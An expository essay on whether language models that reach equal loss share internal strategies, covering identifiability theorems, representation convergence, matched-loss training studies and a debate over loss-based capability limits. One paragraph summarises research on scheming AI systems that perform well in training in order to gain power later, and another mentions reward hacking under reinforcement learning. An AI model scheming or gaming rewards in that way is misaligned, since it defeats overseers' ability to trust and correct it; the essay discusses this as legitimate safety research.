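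A gain of 0.00005 nats is also not trivial by the standards of training. According to the refitted formula, a model of Chinchilla's size would need about 120 million more parameters, or 2.5 billion more tokens of text, to lower its loss by that much. Exact addition would be well worth learning if it took up less capacity than those extra parameters provide. The comparison with seeds doesn't apply here, because it concerns what an observer can detect in the final loss. Gradient descent works on individual tokens, where the difference is half a nat, and 1.4 trillion tokens would include 140 million sums.

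The second part of the objection is that strategies compete for capacity. Weights used for a clumsy method are not available for anything else, so the method also raises the loss on other text. This argument is weaker because it can equally favour the heuristic. If exact addition took up capacity that would lower the loss more elsewhere, the best model of that size would not add exactly.

Competition for parameters may also be weak. *Dmitry's Koan* describes evidence that networks use only a fraction of their parameters to generalise, perhaps a tenth in a typical network that recognises handwritten digits. With enough training, the rest can memorise individual confusing examples, each for a tiny improvement in loss. This supports the claim that training picks up very small gains. But a network with spare parameters can also keep a wasteful method without predicting any worse. According to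 the post, real models are often not trained long enough to use up their spare parameters.

The reply to the objection is that gradient descent never uses the exact gradient. Each step estimates it from one batch of text, and the sampling error differs from batch to batch. If a better method improves prediction only slightly compared with this noise, training selects for it only weakly, and chance may determine whether the model learns it.

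How weak a pull on the weights can be and still take effect depends on the number of training steps. In a simple model, a steady pull adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors add up only in proportion to its square root. A pull one-hundredth as strong as the noise in a single step therefore stands out after about 10,000 steps, while a pull one ten-thousandth as strong needs about 100 million. Chinchilla's batches grew from 1.5 to 3 million tokens, which implies between 470,000 and 930,000 steps. That would be ample for the first pull to take effect but too few for the second to stand out from the noise.

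On these numbers, the objection holds for ordinary addition, because every batch would contain at least 150 sums, all favouring the more accurate method. The reply holds for a pattern that occurs once in 10 billion tokens. It would appear about 140 times in training, nearly every batch would contain no instance of it, and a penalty of 0.5 nats each time would add only 0.00000000005 to the average loss. A heuristic can also move from the first case to the second as it improves. Once it gets 999 sums in 1,000 right, only the remaining one creates much training pressure to replace it.

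Besides frequency, it matters whether small changes lead to an improvement, because gradient descent adjusts the weights only slightly at each step. Suppose exact addition needs three components that are useless until all of them are in place. The gradient would then not push a model with a decent heuristic towards any of them, however common sums were and however much exact addition would eventually reduce the loss. The noise is not the obstacle in this case, and it may even help by moving the weights to a point where the gradient does push towards the components.

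Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), the longer work that includes his essay on slack, is about AI systems that perform well in training as a means of gaining power later. Such a system would have to do extra reasoning, which might lower its score. Carlsmith warns that arguments based on the number of goals compatible with good performance can neglect the pressure that training applies, but he allows in a footnote that the effect of the extra reasoning could also "end up in the noise". To decide which is true of a particular strategy, we would need to know how often it lowers the score, by how much, and whether small steps lead away from it, and we can't learn any of these from the size of the gap.

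## Why nearly equal predictions can come from different internals

If two models make exactly the same predictions and use all their dimensions, a linear map relates their final layers. But the predictions of trained models never match exactly, and nearly equal predictions do not imply nearly matching final layers, so this theorem is not useful in practice. Two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though one has an ability that the other lacks, or their final layers have incompatible layouts.

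### An ability that a tiny divergence can remove

Reizinger and colleagues call a property of a distribution p ε-non-identifiable if some distribution q lacks it even though KL(p‖q) is at most ε. This can happen even if every context has a positive probability. Only one set of predictions then achieves the lowest possible loss, but a model with slightly higher loss can still lack a property that the perfect predictor has.

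Their example is in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. A prompt might list three countries with their capitals and end with a fourth country. The example builds on a simplified account of pretraining text by Xie and colleagues (2022), in which every document has a hidden concept. The concept determines a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. A perfect predictor of such text has to infer the concept from the tokens so far. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this predictor's top answer to the last item is correct once the prompt contains enough examples.

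Reizinger and colleagues then alter this predictor so that it makes the same predictions almost everywhere, but after a few prompts with a chosen number of examples it swaps the probabilities of the two most likely answers, making its top answer wrong. If those probabilities are a and b, the swap adds a divergence of (a − b) log (a/b) in that context. For 0.90 and 0.05 this is 2.5 nats, a large error. But as these prompts get longer, their probability and their share of the average divergence fall towards zero. The altered predictor therefore stays within any chosen ε of the original if the prompts are long enough. If the altered contexts made up a billionth of the text, they would add 0.0000000025 nats per token. Even the most consistent sets of training runs vary by about 0.0002 nats, 80,000 times as much.

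The proof uses a different altered predictor for each prompt length, so it doesn't produce a single model that fails at in-context learning altogether. It also doesn't show that training would ever produce one of these predictors. A network would probably need extra machinery to recognise the chosen prompts and swap the answers. Reizinger and colleagues stress that language models do learn in context, even though a low loss does not guarantee it.

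### Rearranging the final layer

Anyone who tried the right prompts would notice the altered predictor. But two models' final layers can differ even when the models make almost the same predictions in every context, as Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025. Their theorem covers the same models as the linear identifiability theorem, which score token y in context x as f(x) · g(y), the dot product of the context's representation and the token's unembedding. If f(x) and g(y) have two entries each, we can draw them as arrows on a plane. A simplified version with four tokens shows how the construction works.

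1. Give each token an arrow of length ρ. "Cat" points east, "dog" north, "car" west and "bus" south. Every context has one likely next token, and the context's own arrow has length 1 and points the same way as that token's. The likely token then scores ρ, the two tokens at right angles to it score 0, and the opposite one scores −ρ.

2. Make a second model by swapping two token arrows, so that "car" points south and "bus" points west.

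3. Turn the contexts to match. Contexts that lead to "car" now point south, those that lead to "bus" point west, and the rest stay where they were.

4. Lengthen the token arrows in both models, but leave the context arrows alone.

After the third step, both models still give the likely token the same probability (0.907 when ρ is 3) and differ only on unlikely tokens. In a context that leads to "cat", the original model gives "bus" a probability of 0.045 and "car" 0.002, and the swapped model exchanges these two values. As ρ grows, the difference between the models' scores grows in proportion, but the KL divergence weights that difference by probabilities that shrink exponentially, so the divergence goes to zero.

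The context vectors do not change as ρ grows, so the two models' final layers never become more alike. The vectors for "cat" and "car" contexts point in opposite directions in the original model but are at right angles in the swapped one. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn the original layout into the swapped one.

The full proof works in any number of dimensions above one and rules out all continuous maps, not just linear ones. It includes contexts on either side of the border between two tokens. Some of these contexts turn and others stay, so contexts that were almost in the same place end up a quarter-turn apart, which is impossible under a continuous map.

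Nielsen and colleagues also simulated such pairs in two dimensions, with the tokens spaced evenly around a circle. They compared the final layers by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates two representations and 0 if they have no linear relation at all. (In the four-token example it is 0.5, because one of the two directions still matches.)

| Length of token arrows | Probability of the likely token, four-token example | KL divergence, four-token example | KL divergence, simulation | Mean canonical correlation, simulation |
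|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 0.887 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.99999997 | 0.0000003 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A corollary applies the same construction to the loss. If only one token can follow each context, the entropy floor is zero, and both models' losses approach zero as the arrows get longer. In the four-token example, their losses are exactly equal, at 0.097 nats for length 3 and 0.000012 nats for length 12. Two models can therefore be arbitrarily close to perfect prediction even when no linear map relates their final layers.

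The corollary does not cover ordinary text, in which several tokens can follow most contexts. To predict such text well, a model must get the relative scores of all plausible tokens right, which restricts where their arrows can go. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, which leaves the other tokens' scores much freer. But a token that is implausible in one context is likely in another, where its arrow matters. How much freedom this leaves a real language model is unknown.

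### Trained image classifiers

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same rearrangement in trained networks. They trained image classifiers from ten seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each network a final layer of only two numbers so they could plot it. Some pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs or automobiles and trucks, were neighbours every time, but other pairs were not. Airplanes were next to birds in five of the networks, and frogs came between them in four more.

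In one pair of networks, trucks lay between automobiles and ships in the first and between automobiles and horses in the second. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18 nats, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13 nats, almost as large as their losses, so their predictions were not nearly equal. The pair therefore shows that similar losses can go with different layouts, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. The two-number final layer also forces the ten classes into a ring where each has only two neighbours, while a language model's final layer has far more dimensions.

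Another of their experiments suggests that larger networks differ less from one another. They trained small networks to classify points on a plane by direction, using 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units per layer. They kept the networks that were more than 90% accurate. In the wider networks, the predictions and the final layers were more alike across seeds. Roeder and colleagues had reported a similar trend as models and datasets grew. Large networks may therefore rarely have the mismatched arrangements that the theorem allows, although neither finding rules them out.

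### Closeness that does guarantee similar layers

KL divergence gives no guarantee because it hardly counts unlikely tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a measure that counts every token equally. A model's logits are its token scores before softmax, here shifted so that they average zero in each context. If u and u′ are the logits of two models, the squared logit distance is

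d² = average over contexts of Σ (u(y) − u′(y))²

where the sum runs over all tokens y. In the four-token example, d² is 2ρ². As the arrows grow from length 3 to length 12, the KL divergence falls from 0.129 to 0.00007, but d² rises from 18 to 288.

A small logit distance does force the final layers to be similar. The 2026 paper proves that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where M is the number of dimensions in the final layer and μ is the variance of the logits along whichever of their M directions varies least. The least variable direction matters because a small difference in logits could otherwise hide a complete mismatch there.

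KL divergence does limit the logit distance if the models' probabilities stay away from zero. If every probability in both models is at least τ, for some τ below 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL

A similar but weaker bound holds if only one of the two models meets this condition.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Probabilities add up to 1, so τ can be at most 0.00002. With that value and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the right-hand side is about 230,000. Spread over all the tokens, this allows a typical logit to differ by about 2.2, enough to change the token's relative probability by a factor of about nine.

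Even this is the best possible case, because a model with τ = 0.00002 would have to give every token the same probability. If the smallest probability is instead one in 100 million, the bound allows a typical difference of about 165. Two log-probabilities in that range can't differ by more than 18.4, so the bound excludes nothing. A better proof would not help much, since Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on 1/τ is tight up to logarithmic factors. The bound is informative only when the KL divergence is about as small as τ.

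### What distillation loses

The weakness of KL divergence matters for distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher", usually by minimising the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained this way with students trained to minimise the squared logit distance, using five teachers per dataset and five students per teacher. The three datasets were a set of artificial points in seven classes; CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes; and SUB, which contains generated pictures of birds in 33 classes, each bird with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour.

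| Dataset | Student minimises | Accuracy on classes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.58 | – |
| Artificial points | Logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 | – |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
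| SUB | Logit distance | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The SUB teachers classified 91% of the birds correctly, and a linear probe on their final layer identified 92% of the attributes. The KL-trained students classified birds slightly better than their teachers, but a probe identified only 6% of the attributes, compared with 3% for guessing. So a linear probe that works on one model can fail on another that does the task equally well, even after refitting.

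These experiments don't compare the two methods at the same KL divergence. On the artificial points and on SUB, the students trained on logit distance also had a lower KL divergence from their teachers than the KL-trained students, so part of the difference in representations may come from the KL-trained students matching their teachers' predictions less closely. None of the experiments used language models, and Nielsen and colleagues warn that scores for unlikely tokens may be mostly noise, which a student would copy.

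The theorems in both papers apply only to the final layer, and the 2025 paper describes identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem. The theorems also prove only that mismatched pairs exist, so experiments on real models are needed to find out whether training tends to produce them.

### Whether trained models converge

Many researchers think real models become more alike. The best-known version of this claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations approach one shared statistical model of reality, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, from May 2026, calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what models converge to.

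In one test of the hypothesis, researchers give pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, they list the ten others with the closest representations. They do the same for its caption, then count how many picture-caption pairs appear on both lists. This neighbour overlap is higher for more capable language models. Their centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, is also higher.

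Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this rise comes from how the scores are calculated. Wider models get a higher CKA by chance when the sample is small. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score of the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that these no longer matched the pictures, recomputed the best score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded this chance level. They did this for 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned pictures. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

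This weaker form of convergence is compatible with the rearranged final layers. In the four-token example, the representations of all the contexts that lead to "car" rotate together, so contexts in a group can keep the same nearest neighbours even though the layout of the groups changes. High neighbour overlap is therefore not evidence that a linear map relates two models.

But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibration can itself remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA is higher for layers whose representations vary in many directions. Calibrating the best score over all layers in effect subtracts the highest of these chance levels, which can grow faster with model size than the similarity does. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead used a fixed layer, either the middle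 or the last, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

The evidence from neighbours also depends on sample size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models on the single nearest neighbour fell about 50-fold as the sample grew, in tests on up to a million pictures, while the overlap between models that process the same type of input at most halved. It concludes that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. Shi and colleagues reply that the nearest neighbours in a larger sample are closer together, so the test becomes stricter as the sample grows. In their tests, the overlap stayed roughly stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the sample.

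*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour overlap is local and doesn't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. The paper also tests the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This structure is global but doesn't depend on exact distances, and the paper reports that it converges too. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models join nearest neighbours, so this result adds little to the neighbour evidence.

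Anyone claiming that models converge on the same internals must also specify which differences to ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that if any linear map is allowed, agreement on a finite sample can become almost trivial. For example, if two models each represent 1,024 inputs with 1,024 linearly independent lists of numbers, some linear map always matches them perfectly. But if the distances between these lists must match exactly, models of different widths will generally fail to match.

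Distances can differ even between models that both reach the lowest possible loss. Shi and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Its final step can undo any invertible linear change to the compressed representation, so the changed versions can all reach the same loss. Under idealised gradient descent, the starting weights determine how far the representation stretches in each direction, and more data does not remove the differences between runs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this variation in stretching. The theory may not apply to ordinary networks, because some of the team's experiments on networks outside its assumptions contradicted its predictions.

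*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the shared transformer architecture and concludes that learning makes representations less alike. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because training can change the number of directions in which a representation varies, which also changes the CKA expected by chance. The paper also finds that trained models are similar mainly in the layers that process the input, and that this similarity does not extend to the computations that turn the input into an answer. If so, models can represent a question similarly but use different internal strategies to answer it.

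## What comparisons of models with equal loss show

The theorem shows that models with nearly equal predictions can differ internally, but not whether ordinary training produces such models. Researchers have tested this by training several models to the same loss and comparing them. They have found many differences, but most are in how well the models perform on other tasks, and one model can outperform another without using a different internal strategy.

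### Matching models on loss

A matched comparison starts with two or more training runs that differ in one factor, such as the random seed, the length of training, the model's size or the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Researchers measure each model's loss on the same text, held out from training, and compare models whose losses agree. If the final losses differ, they can pair checkpoints (copies saved earlier in training) that had reached the same loss. They then compare the matched models' accuracy on a task, performance after further training, or internal representations.

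No two models have exactly the same loss, so comparing models with "equal" loss requires a tolerance. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a difference of less than 0.01 nats as immaterial. Changing the seed can shift a small model's loss by roughly that much, but the amount is not trivial. When the same team doubled the training text for a model of 3 billion parameters, the loss fell only from 1.606 to 1.591. Two models 0.01 apart could therefore differ by two-thirds of the benefit of doubling the training text. Before attributing a better test score to something other than loss, we should ask how much of the improvement the remaining difference in loss could explain.

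Comparing losses per token can also be misleading when models use different tokenisers. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token on tokens that average four characters, and another has 2.5 nats on tokens that average five. Both have a loss of 0.5 nats per character, so they predict the text equally well. Equal loss also depends on the evaluation text, since two models that match on web pages may differ on computer code.

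### Three ways to reach the same loss

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiment that began this line of research. Its models fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token, so they are not quite base models in the usual sense, but the loss works the same way. The team generated much of its text artificially so that it would know the entropy floor. One dataset, with a floor of 3.196 nats, came from a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree. After pretraining, the team trained a linear probe to identify symbols in the tree from the model's representations of the sentence.

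The team first varied the training method. They trained one 235-million-parameter model normally and another with an extra objective designed to make its representations less useful without changing its loss. For a third, hypothetical model, they gave the probe the true probabilities, as if a network had stored them in a lookup table.

| Model | Loss in nats | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
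|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Extra harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The perfect predictor, a lookup table, does worst on both tasks. This doesn't contradict the linear identifiability theorem, which concerns representations that a model uses in a dot product to compute its scores. The lookup table's representations are probabilities, and the probe on the trained models is also applied to positions where no token was hidden and the loss included no prediction.

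A second way to get equal losses is to keep training after the loss has levelled off. When Liu and colleagues did this, probe accuracy rose by another 1.6 percentage points on the grammar and by 4.0 points on text from a hidden Markov model. A third way is to change the model's size. As size increased from 9 million to 950 million parameters, the losses on the grammar all stayed between 3.204 and 3.208, while accuracy on task B rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

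These results vary in how much they matter for ordinary training. The harmful objective shows that a model can have a good loss and bad representations, but it was designed to produce those representations. A probe usually has more numbers to work with in a larger model, which may account for part of the gain from size. The result for longer training is harder to dismiss, since only the number of steps changed.

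On real text the differences were smaller. The team trained two models of 330 million parameters on novels, one with two standard forms of regularisation (weight decay, and dropout, which switches off random units during training) and one with neither. Both had a loss of 1.85. After fine-tuning, the regularised model scored higher on question answering (84.4% against 83.0%) and on judging the sentiment of film reviews (90.8% against 89.5%). Within these groups of models with equal loss, accuracy tended to be higher where the loss was flatter, meaning less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The team also proved that, under idealised conditions, gradient descent drifts towards these flatter regions.

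### A training method that changes the results but not the loss

Liu and colleagues had to damage a model on purpose to get their largest difference between training methods, whereas Nexus is meant to improve one. Its starting point is that pretraining text comes from many sources, such as mathematics, code and general web pages, and the loss is an average over them. The weights that minimise this average might lie far from the best weights for each source or close to all of them, and both arrangements can have the same average loss. Weights that lie close to all of them should also suit a new task better.

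Standard training computes gradients on several small batches at the same weights, adds them up and takes one step. Nexus inserts a loop:

1. Make a temporary copy of the model.
2. Compute the gradient on one small batch and move the copy a short, fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Repeat with the next batch, starting from where the copy now is.
4. After the last batch, measure how far the copy has moved in total, and give that displacement to the ordinary optimiser in place of the gradient.

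Each gradient is computed after the earlier updates, so the total depends on how the batches affect one another. Chen and colleagues show that, on average, this pushes training towards weights at which different batches produce similar gradients. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without the loop, under two schedules for reducing the step size.

| Measure | Standard, first schedule | Nexus, first schedule | Standard, cosine schedule | Nexus, cosine schedule |
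|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 | 1.526 | 1.528 |
| Average of eight tests | 37.1% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 44% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 32% | 40% | 32% | 41% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 47.8% | 48.9% | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 29.6% | 26.6% | 30.5% |

The remaining difference in loss cannot explain the higher averages. Doubling the training text lowered the standard model's loss by 0.015 nats and raised its average by 0.9 points. Nexus lowered the loss by 0.004 nats but raised the average by 3.2 points. Under the cosine schedule, Nexus had the higher average despite a slightly worse loss.

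The individual scores are much less dependable. The paper's headline gain of 15 points on GSM8k disappears under the cosine schedule, and the GPQA result changes sign. The mathematics scores are all whole percentages, which would be consistent with tests of 100 questions each. On a test of that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The main results also give only one figure per setting, with no spread across seeds. The loss on the test material is a steadier sign of a real effect, since Nexus lowered it by about 0.03 nats on average under both schedules.

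The training mixture affects which subjects Nexus improves most. As the share of mathematics rose from 10% to 70%, Nexus's advantage on mathematics shrank, while its advantage on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. Nexus seems to help most with subjects that are scarce in the training text. So the two models may have the same average loss partly because they are good at different things.

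Changing the optimiser does not always change how well a model performs at a given loss. The team also trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that reached a lower pretraining loss than the standard AdamW. When they plotted each checkpoint's loss on the test material against its pretraining loss, the curves for the two optimisers almost coincided, so Muon's better results came from its lower pretraining loss.

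### Runs that differ only in the seed

Changing the random seed gives a better idea of how much models can differ by chance than Nexus or the harmful objective, which were both designed to make a difference. Interest in this question grew with BERT, an early Google model that fills in hidden words. By 2020, researchers adapting language models to new tasks had found that small random variations could substantially change their results. In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, a set of 25 copies of BERT trained with different seeds.

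In *PolyPythias*, the most detailed study of models that predict the next token, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training program cut and shuffled the text. Models of the same size had about the same accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Probes for seven properties of language, including parts of speech, sentiment and which words refer to the same thing, also worked about equally well on them.

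The models agreed less about individual questions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, κ settled at about 0.5. With four options and evenly spread answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two copies choose the same answer on about 62% of the questions, even though they get similar marks.

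Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the models use different strategies. A small model is unsure about many of these questions, and if it gives two options probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change reverses its choice. High agreement doesn't prove that the models share a method either. Agreement was highest, at about 0.7, after only 1,000 training steps, when van der Wal and colleagues suspect the models were all giving the same wrong default answer.

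Two of the 50 runs, both among the largest models, went badly wrong, with sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy. Their weights had started to develop differently from those of the other runs long before a problem appeared in the test scores, although the loss did eventually reveal it.

All these models are tiny by current standards. The largest comparable set the paper mentions is ten models with 7 billion parameters, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. How much seeds matter in frontier models is unknown, and training runs at that scale are so expensive that nobody is likely to pay for ten.

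### Whether a lower loss means a better model after further training

Developers rarely use a base model without training it further, so a natural test is to compare models after that training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the strength of weight decay and then fine-tuned the resulting models on twelve tasks. For one model with a billion parameters, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, while settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave 2.6208 and 2.7064. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the models trained at 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the one trained at 0.1.

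The second of those losses is almost 0.1 nats worse, a gap far too large to treat the two as equal. Worse loss therefore went with better results here, which is more surprising than unequal results at equal loss. Lower loss still tended to go with better results among models that differed only in weight decay, but each group contained at most ten models. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the benefit persists in much larger models.

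In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and tested whether next-token loss predicted which model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better after fine-tuning. Choosing the model with the lower loss was right only 33% to 38% of the time, depending on the task, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

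But a result so far below chance suggests a systematic cause. The variants had different training objectives, and some were trained to fill in missing stretches of text, so they may well be worse at next-token prediction and still be better starting points. When Zeng and colleagues measured the loss on filling in missing text instead, the model with the lower loss was the better one in 61% to 70% of pairs. The study is a good reason not to compare models with different objectives on a single loss, but it provides little evidence about models with the same objective and the same loss.

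There is also a purely mathematical reason why equal losses can go with unequal success. Suppose each question has one right answer and we let a model try several times. Model A always gives the right answer a probability of 1/2. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of questions and 1/1,024 on the other 10%. Their losses are identical:

Model A: log 2 = 0.693 nats

Model B: 0.1 × log 1,024 = 0.693 nats

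Which model does better depends on how many attempts each gets per question. With one attempt, A succeeds half the time and B about 90% of the time. With ten attempts, A fails on 0.1% of questions and B on 9.9%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, built a theory around this difference. For a response y drawn from the true distribution p, they define the coverage profile of a model q as the probability that q makes the response at least N times too unlikely:

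Cov(N) = P[ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N ]

A low Cov(N) is good. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, while Cov(N) describes the ratio's upper tail. For N = 10, Cov(N) is 0 for Model A and 0.1 for Model B. The theory shows that when a system makes about N attempts and keeps the best, the tail determines whether it succeeds. Coverage probably also matters for reinforcement learning, which needs a model to produce good answers now and then before it can reward them.

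A low loss does put some limit on the tail:

Cov(N) ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

This limit is nearly useless for long answers, because the KL divergence is measured over the whole response and usually grows with its length. If a 500-token answer had the refitted Chinchilla gap of 0.16 nats at every token, the total would be 80 nats, and the formula would exclude nothing until N exceeded about 10^35. Real coverage can be much better than the limit. The paper proves that next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the KL divergence is large. In its experiments on finding paths through graphs, the divergence rose with the length of the answer, but coverage did not. During one training run, however, the divergence kept improving while coverage at times got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one to sample from repeatedly.

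### The dispute over loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He argued that new abilities have followed improvements in loss. For example, a model with a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's internal code began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He also wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, which greatly limits the use of loss as a guide to what goes on inside a model.

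Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can add a great deal of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures, which compare pretraining loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many tests.

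| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game such a limit, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score.

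The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure does not capture later gains, that the entropy floor is unknown, and that developers who use different data are hard to compare. Kaplan's table also gives Pachocki some support, since neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. However, the OpenAI losses may not be fully comparable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

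Kaplan's figures are weaker evidence about internal strategies than they first appear, because they don't compare base models that reached the same loss in different ways. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 may well share a base model or have closely related ones, and the large differences in their scores come mostly from what OpenAI did after training the base models. The table shows that a base model's loss is a poor predictor of what further training can bring out of it, but it doesn't show whether two base models with a loss of 0.904 work in the same way.

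### Better performance or a different method

In nearly every experiment above, we can't tell from a difference in accuracy alone whether the models use different methods. If one model solves 44% of a set of problems and another solves 59%, the second may use a better method, but it may also use the same method with fewer mistakes or know more facts. In the Nexus experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the improved model still solved more than 95% of the GSM8k problems the standard model had solved, and solved others too. We would expect this if the improved model used the same method more reliably, but a better method could also produce this result.

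Models that perform equally well can also differ internally. The Nexus paper cites evidence that Muon produces weight matrices of higher rank than AdamW, meaning that they use more independent directions, although models trained with the two optimisers do equally well at equal loss. Han and colleagues found that with stronger weight decay, linear probes for sentiment and topic generally worked better at every layer, and the rank of the matrices that determine where attention goes fell by about half. These differences concern how the models store and route information, so the models could still run the same algorithm.

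Liu and colleagues do give one example in which the strategies themselves differ, because they constructed both networks by hand. Each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the task is to predict one that is hidden. One network adds up the visible brackets, counting each opening bracket as −1 and each closing bracket as +1. If the total is +1, the hidden bracket must be an opening one. The other network passes the brackets through many units with random weights and combines the results to give the right answer for every valid sentence. Both predict perfectly. If the task changes to counting the imbalance in an arbitrary string of brackets, the first network's sum is already the answer, while the second network has only memorised values for strings that were almost balanced.

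These two networks could not have been told apart by their answers on valid sentences alone. The same was very nearly true of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks. Comparisons of models trained on natural text to equal loss have so far found differences in scores, answers to individual questions and geometry, but none has identified two different algorithms for the same task.

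## How to test which strategy a model uses

The easiest way to test which strategy a model uses is to look for inputs to which the candidate strategies respond differently, because this doesn't require access to the weights. Lists of consecutive numbers distinguish the sorting networks in this way, and strings with unbalanced brackets would distinguish the two bracket networks. Researchers with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model on a small new task, train probes to read information from its activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs), or change the activations and see how the output responds. These tests are all better at ruling out strategies than at confirming one.

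### Inputs on which the strategies disagree

To find inputs that separate two strategies, we need to know where one of them should fail. When a language model adds two numbers, for example, it writes the answer from left to right, so it has to commit to the first digit before writing the others. In 327 + 278, the hundreds digits add to 5, but the answer is 605 because the tens and ones produce a carry.

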